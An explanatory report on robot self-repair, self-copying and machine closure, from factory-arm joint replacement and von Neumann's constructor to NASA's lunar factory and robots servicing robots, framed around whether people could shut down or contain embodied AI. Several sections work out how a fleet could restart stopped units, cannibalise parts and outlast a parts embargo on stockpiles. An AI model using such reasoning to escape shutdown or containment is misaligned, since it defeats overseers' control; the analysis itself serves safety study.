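# Self-repairing and self-copying robots, and what they would change for shutting down AI

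## Self-repair, self-copying and the means of stopping a machine

In robotics, self-repair means restoring a machine's lost function without human work, whether the machine repairs itself or other machines repair it. Physical self-replication means that a machine, or a group of machines like it, builds a working copy of that machine. Engineers want both for places where no mechanic can go, such as deep space or the sea floor. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence are interested in them because machines wear out, and embodied AI, meaning an AI system that acts on the physical world through a robot or other machine, can do only what its machines can do.

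The American research institute RAND expects the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh their risks. But it warns that robots with high mobility and dexterous hands could bring "significant systemic vulnerabilities" once somebody combines them with artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). For now, any such robot would depend on people to keep it running.

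### A worn joint, step by step

Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, sells factory arms with six joints in a row from base to wrist. Each joint contains an actuator, which is the motor, gearing and associated parts that move it. Suppose the elbow actuator of one arm begins to wear out.

The first step in a repair is noticing the fault. The arm detects some faults itself, because its controller stops the motion when the joints cannot follow the planned path, and records the fault. People do much of the rest of the detection by eye and with hand tools. Universal Robots' *Service Handbook* (2026) schedules checks for cracked lids, worn seals, damaged cables and loose bolts, and a technician repeats several of them after any heavy collision.

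To diagnose the fault, a technician then copies the log files to a Windows computer and studies graphs of each joint's position, velocity, acceleration, current and torque at the moment it occurred. The software highlights critical error codes that turn up often, but the company leaves the technician to interpret them. Robots that inspect industrial plant also rely on people to interpret what they record. As the trade magazine Maintworld's *The Last Technician* puts it, "Robots gather data, but humans still decide and act." An experienced technician can compare an odd reading with cases he remembers, whereas a robot needs explicit thresholds for what is normal, degraded or unacceptable, and few machines come with these.

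The owner now orders a new joint from a distributor and has to get the right one, because some joints made before 12 November 2020 fit the elbow of the larger UR10e arm but may damage its housing.

A technician replaces the joint by hand. The technician cuts the mains power, puts on an earthed wristband to protect the circuit boards from static electricity, takes off the lid and seal, unplugs the power and data cables, and removes the screws while holding up the joint so that it does not fall. The new joint goes on in reverse order. Each screw has a set torque, which on the mid-sized UR5e is 4 newton-metres at the shoulder and 1.3 at the wrist. Some joints have clamps instead. For these, the technician tightens one side until a gap of 1 to 1.5 millimetres remains, tightens the other side fully, and goes back to the first. Universal Robots' *Joint Replacement Manual* (2025) warns that the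 screw heads strip easily. A trained person can do all this without difficulty, but for a robot it is a long series of small contact tasks, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the part.

The last step is recalibration. When the power returns, the controller prompts a person to verify the joints by moving each one with on-screen arrows and pressing "Valid" or "Failed". Replacing a joint also voids the arm's factory calibration. The technician can find the new joint's zero position with a spirit level, or use a procedure that Universal Robots describes as automatic. For the automatic procedure, someone has to supply special tooling and a second arm of the same size and generation.

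Humanoid robots are newer, but the division of labour looks much the same. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is the company's own account of eleven months in a South Carolina car plant, where its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours. The forearm failed more often than any other part, so Figure's engineers redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model, removing a circuit board and the moving cables. They also counted how often a person had to pause or reset the robot, but the company published only its target of zero interventions per shift, not the actual count.

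1X, another humanoid maker, hires people to repair its robots. Its job advertisement *Robot Service Technician* (2026) offers 25 to 43 dollars an hour for work that includes repairing joints, motor components and rope-driven systems. 1X also advertises for technicians to visit customers' homes, with a "Parts Advisor" to make sure they arrive with the right spares.

### Five levels of ability

Researchers use "self-repairing" for very different things. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) uses it for a robot that talks a person through a repair. In its tests, an animated robot interface gave spoken guidance while people worked on a hardware puzzle. This may well make repairs easier for people with no training, but it is not self-repair in the sense used here, because a person does the physical work. The word can cover five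 separate abilities.

| Ability | What the machine does | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Working around damage | Moves differently, relying on the parts that still work | The lost part |
| Healing a material | Restores a cracked or cut material in place | A remedy for failed motors, electronics and other materials |
| Swapping in a ready-made part | Removes a failed part and fits a spare | A source of spares |
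| Making the part | Produces the spare from raw or stock material | The material, and any component beyond its own manufacturing |
| Building a whole copy | Puts together a second working machine | Whatever parts and materials it cannot produce |

Adapting to damage can look more like recovery than it is. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes an experiment from about 2015 in which researchers in Paris damaged two legs of a six-legged robot. The robot's software found a hopping gait faster than its original walk, but the legs stayed broken. Jean-Baptiste Mouret, one of the researchers, thought of this as the short-term half of recovery. The robot can limp back to base, but something else then has to fully repair it.

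Healing does remove the damage, within limits. The robot skin in *VSL-Skin* (2026) contains struts of Field's metal, an alloy that melts at a low temperature. When an overload fractures a strut, one heating cycle restores it. Cells too damaged for heating to restore need ordinary workshop repair, which means trimming them out and gluing the skin back together.

Swapping parts can restore any function for which a spare exists. In 2014 Dextre, a Canadian robot carried by an arm on the International Space Station, replaced a faulty camera on that arm. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes how a robot made of magnetic bars dropped a "dead" bar and picked up a fresh one. The paper's title refers to robots growing and mending themselves by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. Each bar is a small machine with its own motors and battery, built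 by people from more than $200 worth of shop-bought components.

Making such a part is much harder than fitting it. At the time of the Paris experiment, researchers at the University of Oslo were 3D-printing the structural pieces of their robots, but they still bought the motors and assembled the robots by hand. Printing brackets helps when a bracket breaks, but not when a gearbox wears out or a circuit board burns out.

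The significance of a whole copy depends on closure, the share of what a machine system needs for its upkeep and copying that it can produce itself. A factory that builds a working copy of itself from ore has far higher closure than a robot that assembles one from ten bought modules.

A machine that succeeds at one level may still fail at the levels above or below it. The modules in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) can work out together what shape they form, but they cannot move a new brick into a gap because they have no actuators. One of the magnetic-bar robots came close to copying itself when it lifted a flat arrangement of bars into a second free-standing robot, but it could not have made any of the bars.

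The abilities do support one another. A repaired machine differs slightly from what it was before the damage, which is why the factory arm needed recalibrating. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) presents a soft robotic wrist whose control method adapts to damage and repair alike. A robot with that ability could resume work sooner after a swap, even though it could not have done the swap itself.

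Each of the five can also be either teleoperated or autonomous. The draft *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines teleoperation as "real-time control of motion of robot from a remote site by a human", and autonomy as the ability to perform tasks based on sensing and current state, without human intervention. Operators on the ground guided Dextre's camera swap. In the physical trials by Wyder and colleagues, a person at a keyboard steered the bars or set off pre-programmed movements. These demonstrations are good evidence that the hardware can do the job but poor evidence that software could do it alone, although better software might make that possible without any change to the machine. The distinction matters for control because a teleoperated repair needs a person, who can refuse to continue.

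### One robot or many

The factory arm could not replace its own elbow even with perfect software, because the job begins with cutting the arm's power. A second arm might be able to do it. A robot that repairs only itself can't recover once the damage reaches the parts it uses for repair, but in a group, any working robot may be able to restore a broken one. Hod Lipson, who leads the Columbia University laboratory behind the magnetic bars, has such groups in mind when he asks, in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, "Who is going to take care of these robots?" He answers that robots must eventually do it themselves, because there will be too much of the work for people.

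A group can also keep working for a while without new parts by cannibalisation, which means taking working parts from some machines to keep others running. If one of the original joints fails in each of a hundred six-jointed arms over the years, with the failures spread evenly across the six positions, all hundred arms end up idle without repair. If the fleet strips failed arms for spares as it goes along, the 500 remaining good joints are enough for 83 complete arms. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores every other part that can fail and assumes machines that can do the stripping and fitting. Transplanted joints may also need reconfiguring. Each joint from Universal Robots stores the type of arm it belongs to, and after a transplant from a different type the controller will not release the brakes until someone types in a correction. Still, a shortage of parts would shrink such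 a fleet gradually, whereas an owner with only one arm loses the use of it when a joint wears out.

Control therefore depends more on stopping the group than on stopping any one robot, because switching off one achieves little if its neighbours can switch it on again or build a replacement. The same problem can arise within a single machine. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes walking machines made of legs that can each act as a separate robot, so a machine that breaks apart becomes several smaller working ones. Its designers see this as robustness, because no single failure disables everything, but it also leaves an overseer with no single place at which to stop the machine.

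### Shutdown and containment

Shutdown means making a machine, a fleet or an AI system stop operating when its overseers decide it should. The factory arm has a button on its control panel that halts it and cuts power to the joints. ISO also defines a "protective stop", which halts the motion but keeps the program's place so that work can resume. Neither the button nor the protective stop affects an AI system that runs on a computer elsewhere and sends the arm its commands. Stopping that AI is a separate task, and it may be much harder than stopping the robot.

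A stop is also of little use if the machine can undo it. Universal Robots requires a deliberate human action to restart an arm after its controller has halted it, and withdraws the warranty from customers who automate the reset. Customers can still automate it, so human control of the restart depends on a rule rather than a technical limit.

Containment means limiting where an AI system can act, spread or obtain resources. A fence around a robot and a software limit on how far its arm can reach are simple physical examples. Refusing to deliver spare parts is also containment because it limits resources, and if it lasts long enough it becomes a slow shutdown.

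Today's robots depend on people for repairs, replacement joints and electricity. The opposite extreme is what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, described in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* as AI with enough factories, mines and robots to keep multiplying without any human labour. A wide range of machines falls between the two, doing some of their own upkeep and relying on people for the rest. Whether overseers can stop such machines by withholding labour, parts and power depends on which needs the machines can already meet themselves, how long they can run on their stocks, and whether the people who control the supplies would be able and willing to cut them off.

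## What theory says a self-maintaining machine needs

In the late 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann began to ask what a machine would need to contain to build another machine as capable as itself. He was thinking about copying, but repair has most of the same requirements, because machines that can make every part of a copy can also make their own spares. His answer and later work based on it amount to a list of what robots would need to do without people.

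People who think a machine cannot copy itself tend to give one of two reasons. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces both through several centuries of argument. The first is that machines can make only things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line can make cars but cars cannot make an assembly line. The second is that a machine needs a description of itself to build a copy. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

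### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann's machine has four parts:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description
- a controller, C, which switches the constructor and the copier on in turn
- a description, f(A + B + C), of how to build the constructor, the copier and the controller

The controller first starts the copier, which copies the description. It then starts the constructor, which reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the machine joins these three parts to the new copy of the description, producing another complete machine, (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C).

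The description covers the machine's three working parts but not itself, which avoids an infinite regress. The copier gives the new machine a description by duplicating the old one mark by mark, without having to interpret it. The machine therefore uses the same description in two ways, as instructions to follow and as material to copy.

A self-copying machine must both build from its description and copy it. As Doubrovinski (2026) points out in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, a constructor with its own description will build a second constructor, but the second has no description to work from, so it can't build a third. A copier alone can produce more descriptions but not another copier.

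The scheme also answers the objection about cars and assembly lines. If somebody adds the plan of a further device, D, to the description, the next machine will contain both D and the instructions for making it, so offspring can do more than their parents. Freitas and Merkle note that biologists later found the same double use of information in DNA, which enzymes copy without interpreting and which the cell's protein-building machinery translates. Living cells are therefore good evidence that the logic can work in physical matter, although evolution took a very long time to produce them.

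Von Neumann completed a detailed design only for an imaginary world, a grid of squares in which each square has 29 possible states and changes in response to its neighbours. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, one such machine and its description would fill about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. The design shows that self-copying involves no logical contradiction. But the grid has no weight, friction or fuel, so the design gives little idea of how hard self-copying would be for a robot.

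### What the scheme takes for granted

Von Neumann left only an informal sketch of a physical machine. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up one part at a time, checks it against the instructions, throws it back if it doesn't match, and continues until it can join the right parts together. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote him asking his audience to imagine a "practically unlimited supply" of these parts. The sketch assumes that the parts are free and ready-made, but a robot with a worn elbow joint and no distributor has no such supply.

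Von Neumann warned that if the parts of a self-copying machine are too large and do too much, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it." NASA's report *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) gives the trivial example of a robot that copies itself by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. Judging any claim that a robot has copied itself, including those about the laboratory machines described in a later section, therefore requires knowing what the parts were and who made them.

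The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the term *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything that a self-copying machine takes from its surroundings, which could include raw materials, energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of the same history, explains that Zuse judged a machine's autonomy by how complicated a frame it needed. His idea is also useful for containment, because the frame lists the things that overseers could try to withhold.

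Von Neumann's scheme also lacks an energy supply and a way to maintain itself, both of which a long-lasting robot needs. Without maintenance, outside damage could easily put the machine out of action. *The Next Evolution*, the last chapter of that history, adds that a physical version would have to gather and store its materials, repair itself, and clear away dead machines before they clogged its surroundings. Self-repair matters because a machine that takes months to build a copy has to keep working for that long.

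### Copies that get worse

Von Neumann also suspected that there was a "minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative", meaning that each machine below it would build something less capable than itself until the line died out. Above that minimum, machines could build others at least as complex as themselves. He never defined complication precisely.

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) proved the suspicion in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*. They gave each machine a "generation rank", which measures its capacity to produce machines that can themselves produce others. They showed that in most cases rank falls from parent to offspring and never recovers. It stays the same if and only if the parent's rank reaches a certain level, which they named the von Neumann rank threshold. From this they derived the minimum information needed to specify a machine whose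 descendants do not degenerate, and the shortest description of that machine in a given language.

Their example is a simulated two-joint robot arm that moves in a plane. It assembles another arm from components, and the copy succeeds if every component is placed within an allowed tolerance. Small placement errors grew from one generation to the next until an arm could no longer build a working successor. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, the decline stopped. Both outcomes agreed with the calculated thresholds.

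This simulation used a very simple arm with ready-made components, so it does not establish how high the threshold is for a real robot. But robots that repair one another pass on their inaccuracies, much as the simulated arms did, unless something checks the work. The factory arm in the previous section needed recalibration after its new joint was installed, and people supplied the tooling for that. A fleet on its own would need measuring equipment that stays accurate, and would have to replace that equipment as it wore out.

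The same line of theory also applies to groups of machines. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) builds on earlier work by Menezes and Kabamba and describes a set of machines, a set of resources, and a function G that gives the result when machines work on resources. A set of machines M₀ is self-replicating if there is some set of resources R₀ for which G(M₀, R₀) = M₀. No single machine has to build itself, so a lathe, a furnace and an assembly robot could qualify together even though each would fail alone. Worn-out machines can count as resources, which allows cannibalisation, but a finished machine cannot count as a resource for its own production. Because the definition requires only that some suitable set of resources exists, R₀ might be a heap of ore or a warehouse full of motors.

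### Four kinds of closure

Closure measures how far a machine system has moved from relying on ready-made parts to making its own from raw materials. NASA's team divided closure into matter, energy and information, and counted parts under matter. For control, it helps to list parts separately, because different people supply parts and raw materials.

| Closure of | The test | What outsiders can withhold if the machines fail it |
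|---|---|---|
| Matter | Can the machines obtain and work all the materials they consist of? | Metals, plastics, purified chemicals |
| Parts | If somebody took every machine to pieces, could the machines make each piece? | Bearings, motors, chips |
| Energy | Can they generate enough energy, in a usable form? | Grid electricity, fuel |
| Information | Can they direct every step themselves? | Designs, instructions, human operators |

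A system may pass three of these tests and still depend on people. The lunar factory that NASA's team designed could have run under remote control from Earth. It would then have copied its own hardware while people directed it, and without them it would have stopped, even if its hardware worked well.

The machines must also make each part at least as fast as it wears out. If a fleet's workshop makes one good bearing a week while two wear out, the fleet will eventually run out of working bearings, even though it can make every kind it uses.

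Freitas and Zachary (1981), who both worked on the lunar design, stress that a fully closed factory would still take in energy and materials from its surroundings, only without human help. It would no longer need suppliers, but overseers could still stop it by blocking its sunlight or keeping it away from its ore.

Full closure is difficult because a machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. If each part on the list requires, on average, one or more new parts to produce it, the list grows forever. If the average is below one, the list ends. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part and has an average of one half would need 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, which adds up to 2,000. With an average of 0.9, the total is 10,000. The list does end somewhere, since the world's machines, with people running them, make all the world's machines. But that system is enormous, and NASA's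 team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". If the minimum is a large workshop, robots might become self-sufficient without much warning, whereas if it is most of a continent's industry, people would have years to notice.

### NASA's lunar factory

The team worked for ten weeks in the summer of 1980 at the University of Santa Clara in California. In its design, a spacecraft would land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Robots would pave a site by melting the soil with focused sunlight, put up a canopy of solar cells, and assemble a circular factory 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig soil, one section of the factory would extract the chemical elements, another would form them into parts, and a third would assemble machines. Unpacking the seed would take one working year, which the team's tables count as two calendar years. From then on, the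 seed would make 100 tons of its own components every working year, enough for one copy.

These figures have long been used, but they are weaker than they look. Freitas and Zachary explain that the team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much, roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, and partly because it fell between earlier estimates. The team chose one year as a "trial replication time" in much the same way, so any growth projection based on it rests on an assumption. When the team added up the masses of the subsystems, the total was between about 63 and 146 tons. Freitas and Zachary call the design a proof of principle and its numbers "only crude estimates".

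The closure figure of 90 to 96 per cent comes from earlier studies of manufacturing in space, in which the systems did not copy themselves. It is not a NASA finding about a lunar factory. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts", would come from Earth. This report calls them imported parts, meaning components that a machine system cannot make and must get from outside. The examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, all light and hard to make.

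What the team did calculate was closure by chemical element. For each element *n* it worked out an extraction ratio, the kilograms of lunar soil that the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of machine:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the machine's mass, Iₙ is the element's share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of the element that processing recovers, which the team set at 93 per cent.

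An illustrative machine might be half iron and 1 per cent copper. By the team's figures, soil from the Moon's dark plains contains 13.2 per cent iron and 14.4 parts per million copper. One kilogram of machine would therefore require about 4 kilograms of soil for its iron and about 750 for its copper. If everything else is as easy to get as the iron, the factory reaches 99 per cent closure by digging 4 kilograms of soil, but must dig more than 180 times as much to supply the last 1 per cent. It can't easily leave out the copper if its motors have copper windings.

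The team's results followed this pattern. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine, while one designed to use only 18 elements would need 45. In every case the first 90 per cent required only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, and the last few per cent multiplied that amount by ten to a thousand. The team concluded that it might well be better to import the last 5 to 10 per cent, or to design the machines around whatever the local soil contains. These figures cover only the supply of elements, which is the easiest part of closure. Making a working chip is much harder than obtaining enough silicon for it.

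NASA's team thought it reasonable to begin designing such systems immediately, but the agency did not take the project forward. About four decades later, *The Next Evolution* still described a physical machine of this kind with full material closure as "a distant dream". Theory can show that self-copying is possible and identify conditions that any self-copying system must meet. Those conclusions hold however far off the first such machine is, so evidence of how close it is has to come from experiments, factories and supply chains.

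### How far a stock of imports goes

Even so, theory gives a way of working out what partial closure is worth. Imagine a robot of 100 kilograms that is 96 per cent closed by mass. (The figure is borrowed from the top of the space-manufacturing range to make the arithmetic concrete, and no actual robot comes with it.) Each copy needs 4 kilograms of imported parts, so a stock of 400 kilograms allows 100 copies. In general, a stock of S kilograms allows

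S / (m × (1 − c))

copies of a robot with mass *m* and closure *c*. At 90 per cent closure the same stock gives 40 copies, and at 99 per cent it gives 400. An embargo on parts would not stop these robots on the day it began, but it would put a ceiling on their number, and the ceiling disappears only when closure is complete.

This sum counts all kilograms alike, but the scarcest part limits how many copies the robots can build. If every robot needs one processor and the 400 kilograms include only 30 processors, the robots can build only 30 copies, however many bearings they have left over.

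The degree of closure can differ greatly depending on how it is measured. Suppose that the 4 imported kilograms contain 400 of the robot's 1,000 components. The robot is then 96 per cent closed by mass but 60 per cent closed by number of parts. It may be much less closed by function. If the 4 kilograms include everything that moves, senses or computes, then without imports the robots can make only the frame, casing and brackets.

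Those few kilograms can also require more industry than all the rest. A bearing needs hardened steel and very accurate grinding. A processor needs a chip plant, which needs purified chemicals and specialised machines from other factories, each with its own parts list. Going from 96 to 100 per cent could therefore be much harder than reaching 96, and a chart of rising closure by mass would not show this.

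Parts that are hard to make can still be easy to stockpile if they are light. At 10 grams each, a million processors weigh 10 tonnes, which is less than one lorry can carry. Overseers who rely on limiting the supply of chips to control the machines would need to know how many chips the machines already have.

### How much work repair takes

Simple arithmetic suggests that a fleet of robots could keep working without human mechanics, even though robots break down often. Suppose a robot fails once in every F hours of work and each repair takes R hours of robot labour. A fleet that works H hours in total will have H/F failures and spend H × R/F hours repairing them. Repair therefore takes R/F of the fleet's labour, whatever the size of the fleet.

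For example, if each robot fails every 168 working hours, which is once a week if it runs day and night, and each repair takes 10 hours of robot labour, repair uses 10/168, or about 6 per cent, of the fleet's labour. The broken robot also stands idle. If it is out of action for just those 10 hours, each robot works 168 of every 178 hours and spends 10 of them repairing others. That leaves 158 hours for everything else, about 89 per cent of what a fleet that never failed would get done. Even with a failure every 24 working hours, repair would use only 42 per cent of the labour. The fleet can no longer keep up when the repair time, R, reaches the working time between failures, F.

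So a fleet of robots could survive frequent breakdowns if parts were available and robots could do every step of every repair, which they cannot do today. The calculation also assumes that robots fail one at a time. If a design fault or a bad software update disabled most of the fleet at once, there might be too few working robots to repair the rest, even if the average failure rate were manageable. This is one reason why stopping every machine at once could work even if waiting for them to wear out would not.

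Parts are likely to run short long before labour does. A robot that fails weekly needs about 50 repairs a year. If each repair uses 100 grams of imported parts, a hundred robots use 500 kilograms a year. The 400-kilogram stock from the earlier example would last them less than ten months, even if they built no copies.

Some designers would keep that dependence on purpose. According to *More Recent Developments*, Freitas and Merkle suggested that people keep control of either a self-copying machine's software or its supply of raw materials, and that the law prohibit self-copying machines that are not inherently safe. Controlling the supply works only while the machines have no other source and no large reserve. In the example above, the fleet would take most of a year to fail after people cut off the supply, and any improvement in closure or in the lifespan of the imported parts would lengthen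 that time.

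## Experiments on robots that heal, adapt to damage or service themselves

A fleet of robots cut off from its suppliers would last longer if the robots could heal cuts in their own materials, keep working while damaged, or service one another. Researchers have built robots that do each of these things, but the experiments usually involved one robot at a time and damage that the researchers chose.

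### Materials that close their own cuts

A polymer consists of long chain molecules, and chemical bonds hold the chains together. A cut breaks many of those bonds, and in ordinary rubber they stay broken. A self-healing polymer contains bonds that can form again. When the cut faces touch, loose chain ends from each side move into the other, and new bonds join them. Some of these polymers heal at room temperature, while others need heat, light or another trigger.

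*Autonomous self-healing optical sensors for damage intelligent soft-bodied systems* (Bai, Kim and Shepherd, Cornell University, 2022) describes a rubbery polyurethane with two kinds of reversible bond. Its hydrogen bonds are weak and re-form quickly. Its disulfide bonds, which link pairs of sulfur atoms, are much stronger, but in this material they exchange partners readily only when heat allows the polymer chains to move.

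An uncut strip stretches by about 1,150 per cent before it breaks. A strip that was cut and rejoined for one minute at room temperature could stretch by 23 per cent. After an hour it reached about 100 per cent, and 24 days brought no further gain. An hour at 80 °C restored it to 970 per cent. A version with shorter chains recovered about three quarters of its stretch in a day without heat, but it was less elastic, and the team wanted a material that springs back.

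Researchers moulded a self-healing polymer into light guides and laid one along each leg of a soft four-legged robot that moves by inflating air chambers. A small lamp shines into one end of each guide, and a sensor measures the light at the other. Bending changes the amount of light that reaches the sensor, so the controller can follow the leg's movement. A cut blocks almost all the light, which reveals the damage. The signal returns as soon as the cut faces line up, well before the polymer has regained much strength.

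In the main test the researchers stabbed one leg six times. Each time the light fell below a fifth of its normal level, the controller stopped the leg and let it rest, for only a minute after each of the last three stabs. The leg could still bend and detect damage after all six. But its air chambers, made of silicone with embedded fibres that limit tearing, leaked, so the researchers turned up the air pressure by hand after each stab. They also adjusted the light sensor by hand. Bai and colleagues say that a controller could make both adjustments with some extra hardware, which seems likely.

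In a second test, on the whole robot, it responded to a cut on any of its four legs by staying still for three minutes and then turning away from the injured side. It moved less well as the damage built up, because the chambers shared one air supply.

A knife cut is relatively easy for such a robot to heal because it leaves two smooth faces touching. When the team used a hand saw instead, the polymer still healed, though less well. It also healed after the cut faces had spent two days in the air or ten minutes in tap water. Grit or chemicals in the wound could stop the faces from meeting. Robert Shepherd, who leads the Cornell group, explained in The Engineer's *Soft robot detects damage and self-heals* that burns and acid are worse because they change the polymer itself. Missing material is another problem. The light guides kept working with six holes punched through them, but the holes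 didn't fill in. Xie (2024) describes a soft robot meant to recover from removed material and deep lengthwise cuts.

To heal without help, a robot must detect the damage, clean the wound, close it, trigger the healing and check the result. In their 2025 review, *Toward Autonomous Self-Healing in Soft Robotics*, Kashef Tabrizian, Terryn and Vanderborght compare existing robots on these five phases and conclude that most still need a person for at least part of the process. They single out a robot by Tang and colleagues as unusually independent. It senses damage, seals large wounds with a fluid, hardens the fluid with a built-in heater and monitors its own recovery. Even detecting damage can be difficult, because a sensor that responds to pressure may give much the same signal for a small cut as for a firm touch.

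Soft skins carry little load, so a healed tendon in a legged robot is a more demanding test. *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) describes a life-sized leg in which a motor pulls on a tendon containing a metal alloy that melts at 47 °C. After a break, the alloy can melt and fuse again. In earlier designs, an oxide film on the broken faces weakened the join. The new leg uses its own motor to slosh the liquid metal, which breaks up the film. After a hard landing snapped the tendon and the alloy healed, the leg did 13 squats without the tendon breaking again. In bench tests, healed tendons held tens of kilograms.

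That strength is useful, but the motor pulling the tendon was ordinary, as were the Cornell robot's lamps, light sensors, circuit board and air valves. Healing works on material that only has to hold together, stretch or let light through. A gear with a missing tooth needs hard metal in exactly the right shape. A worn battery has changed chemically throughout, and a burnt-out chip has lost circuits far too fine for a flowing polymer or alloy to restore. Better healing materials would therefore reduce a fleet's need for replacement skins, seals, tendons and soft actuators, but would barely reduce its need for the parts that are hardest to make.

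### Moving differently with the damage in place

A damaged robot may also be able to do its job in another way. It can find that way by diagnosing the damage or by trying alternatives until one works.

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that built a model of its own body. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models that could explain the result. It then chose a movement for which the models predicted different results, to help identify the most accurate one. After several rounds, it used the best model to plan a gait. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the sensor readings no longer fitted the model, so the robot revised the model and planned a new gait.

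Those early self-models were little more than stick figures, according to Columbia Engineering, where Lipson's group has since continued the work. A robot arm there can now use a short video of itself to build a full model of how its body moves. Popular Science's *Like babies and dancers, this robot learns from studying itself* describes a test in which the group fitted the arm with a 3D-printed "damaged" limb, and the arm changed its movements to compensate. Using video makes self-modelling much more practical, because cameras are cheap and most robots already have one. However, the researchers chose the damage, and the arm did not repair or replace the limb.

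Antoine Cully and colleagues took the second route in 2015 with the six-legged Paris robot from the first section. Before any damage, they used a computer simulation of the intact robot to map thousands of gaits and estimate how well each would work. The damaged robot tried the most promising gait and measured its speed. If the gait did poorly, the software also lowered its estimates for similar gaits and picked the next one from a different part of the map. The robot usually found a workable gait in under two minutes, without diagnosing what had broken. Communications of the ACM reports that with one kind of damage, the robot moved more easily on its back.

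Newer controllers try to adapt without stopping to search. Robotics Center (2026) briefly describes DARCON, a neural controller inspired by how stick insects cope with losing legs, which lets legged robots adjust to a lost limb by themselves. The description accompanies a video and gives no success rates, so it is weak evidence of the controller's reliability. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* describes in more detail how the soft wrist from the first section adapts to both damage and repair. The wrist's software represents each actuator's current condition as a small set of learned numbers and uses them to control movement. This method is faster than many standard calibration procedures for rigid machines.

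These robots compensated for damage with their limited spare capacity but repaired nothing. A six-legged robot that loses two legs can walk on the other four, though those may wear faster because they carry more weight. A robot with only one gripper has no substitute if the gripper's motor fails. In a fleet without supplies, adaptation would only delay the need for new parts, though perhaps for a long time if the robots' bodies were well chosen. Robots made of separate modules can rearrange themselves more freely, and one that Wyder and colleagues built from magnetic bars re-formed a connection that had broken in a fall.

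### Robots that work on robots

Repairing a worn or broken part usually requires tools or a replacement. In 2019 researchers at the University of Tokyo programmed a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, to tighten its own screws. They gave the robot a computer model of its body with the exact position of every screw (Ackerman, 2019, *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves*). The PR2 could tighten easily reached screws by holding a driver and continuously turning its wrist, but in tight spots it had to use an Allen key, letting go and gripping it again after each small turn. It could not reach its whole body, so a complete service would have needed a second robot. The same skill let it screw a hook onto itself for carrying a tote bag (Boing Boing, 2019).

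Five years later, in *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had robot arms replace a finger on another robot, and this time recorded how often they succeeded. They used a pair of inexpensive arms with simple grippers and four cameras. The arms had to pull a worn-out or unwanted finger from its slot, pick up a replacement, turn it the right way round and push it in with millimetre accuracy. They succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, each with a limit of 80 seconds. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly lie between about 53 and 89 per cent.

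New Atlas' *AI-powered robots can now autonomously repair other bots* reports that the arms worked without a person steering them and that the demonstration video was one continuous shot. The word "autonomously" in the headline is accurate for the movements, but most of the decisions had been made before the repair began.

| Part of the job | PR2 screws, 2019 | ALOHA finger, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a fault | The robot could tell that its pose did not match its model | None needed, since every trial called for a new finger |
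| Finding the faulty part | A person pointed to the loose screw, or the robot checked screws in turn | The researchers fixed it in advance |
| Supplying the part | None needed for tightening | A spare finger lay on the table |
| Physical work | Done by the robot | Done by the robot |
| Trials and success rate | Ackerman reports neither | 20 trials, 75 per cent |

People also did much of the work beforehand, by steering the ALOHA arms through the finger replacement 5,247 times. From these demonstrations, a neural network learned to turn camera images and joint positions into similar movements, planned one second at a time. It also learned from the operators to use the camera on the idle arm to get a better view of the slot, and to try again after a failed insertion. It tended to fail when the finger started in a position that was rare in the demonstrations, such as upside down.

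In the same paper, the arms also had to hang up a shirt. Training the network on half of the demonstrations did not reduce success when the shirt started out flat and centred, but cut it from 70 to 20 per cent when the shirt started out crumpled and rotated. A broken robot in a factory is likely to be closer to the crumpled shirt, with bent parts, dirt and cables in the way.

On the other hand, the arms had no force sensors, nobody had calibrated them precisely, and their mounting positions differed by several millimetres between workstations. Zhao and colleagues were surprised that vision alone was enough for such fine insertions. This is relevant to the theoretical worry that errors will build up as machines service one another, because a robot that watches its work and corrects itself may not need to be very accurate to begin with.

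People also need to train the network only once. After that, it can run on any number of similar arms, and no operator has to agree to each repair. Refusing to demonstrate a repair would hold back a fleet only until someone taught the network that repair.

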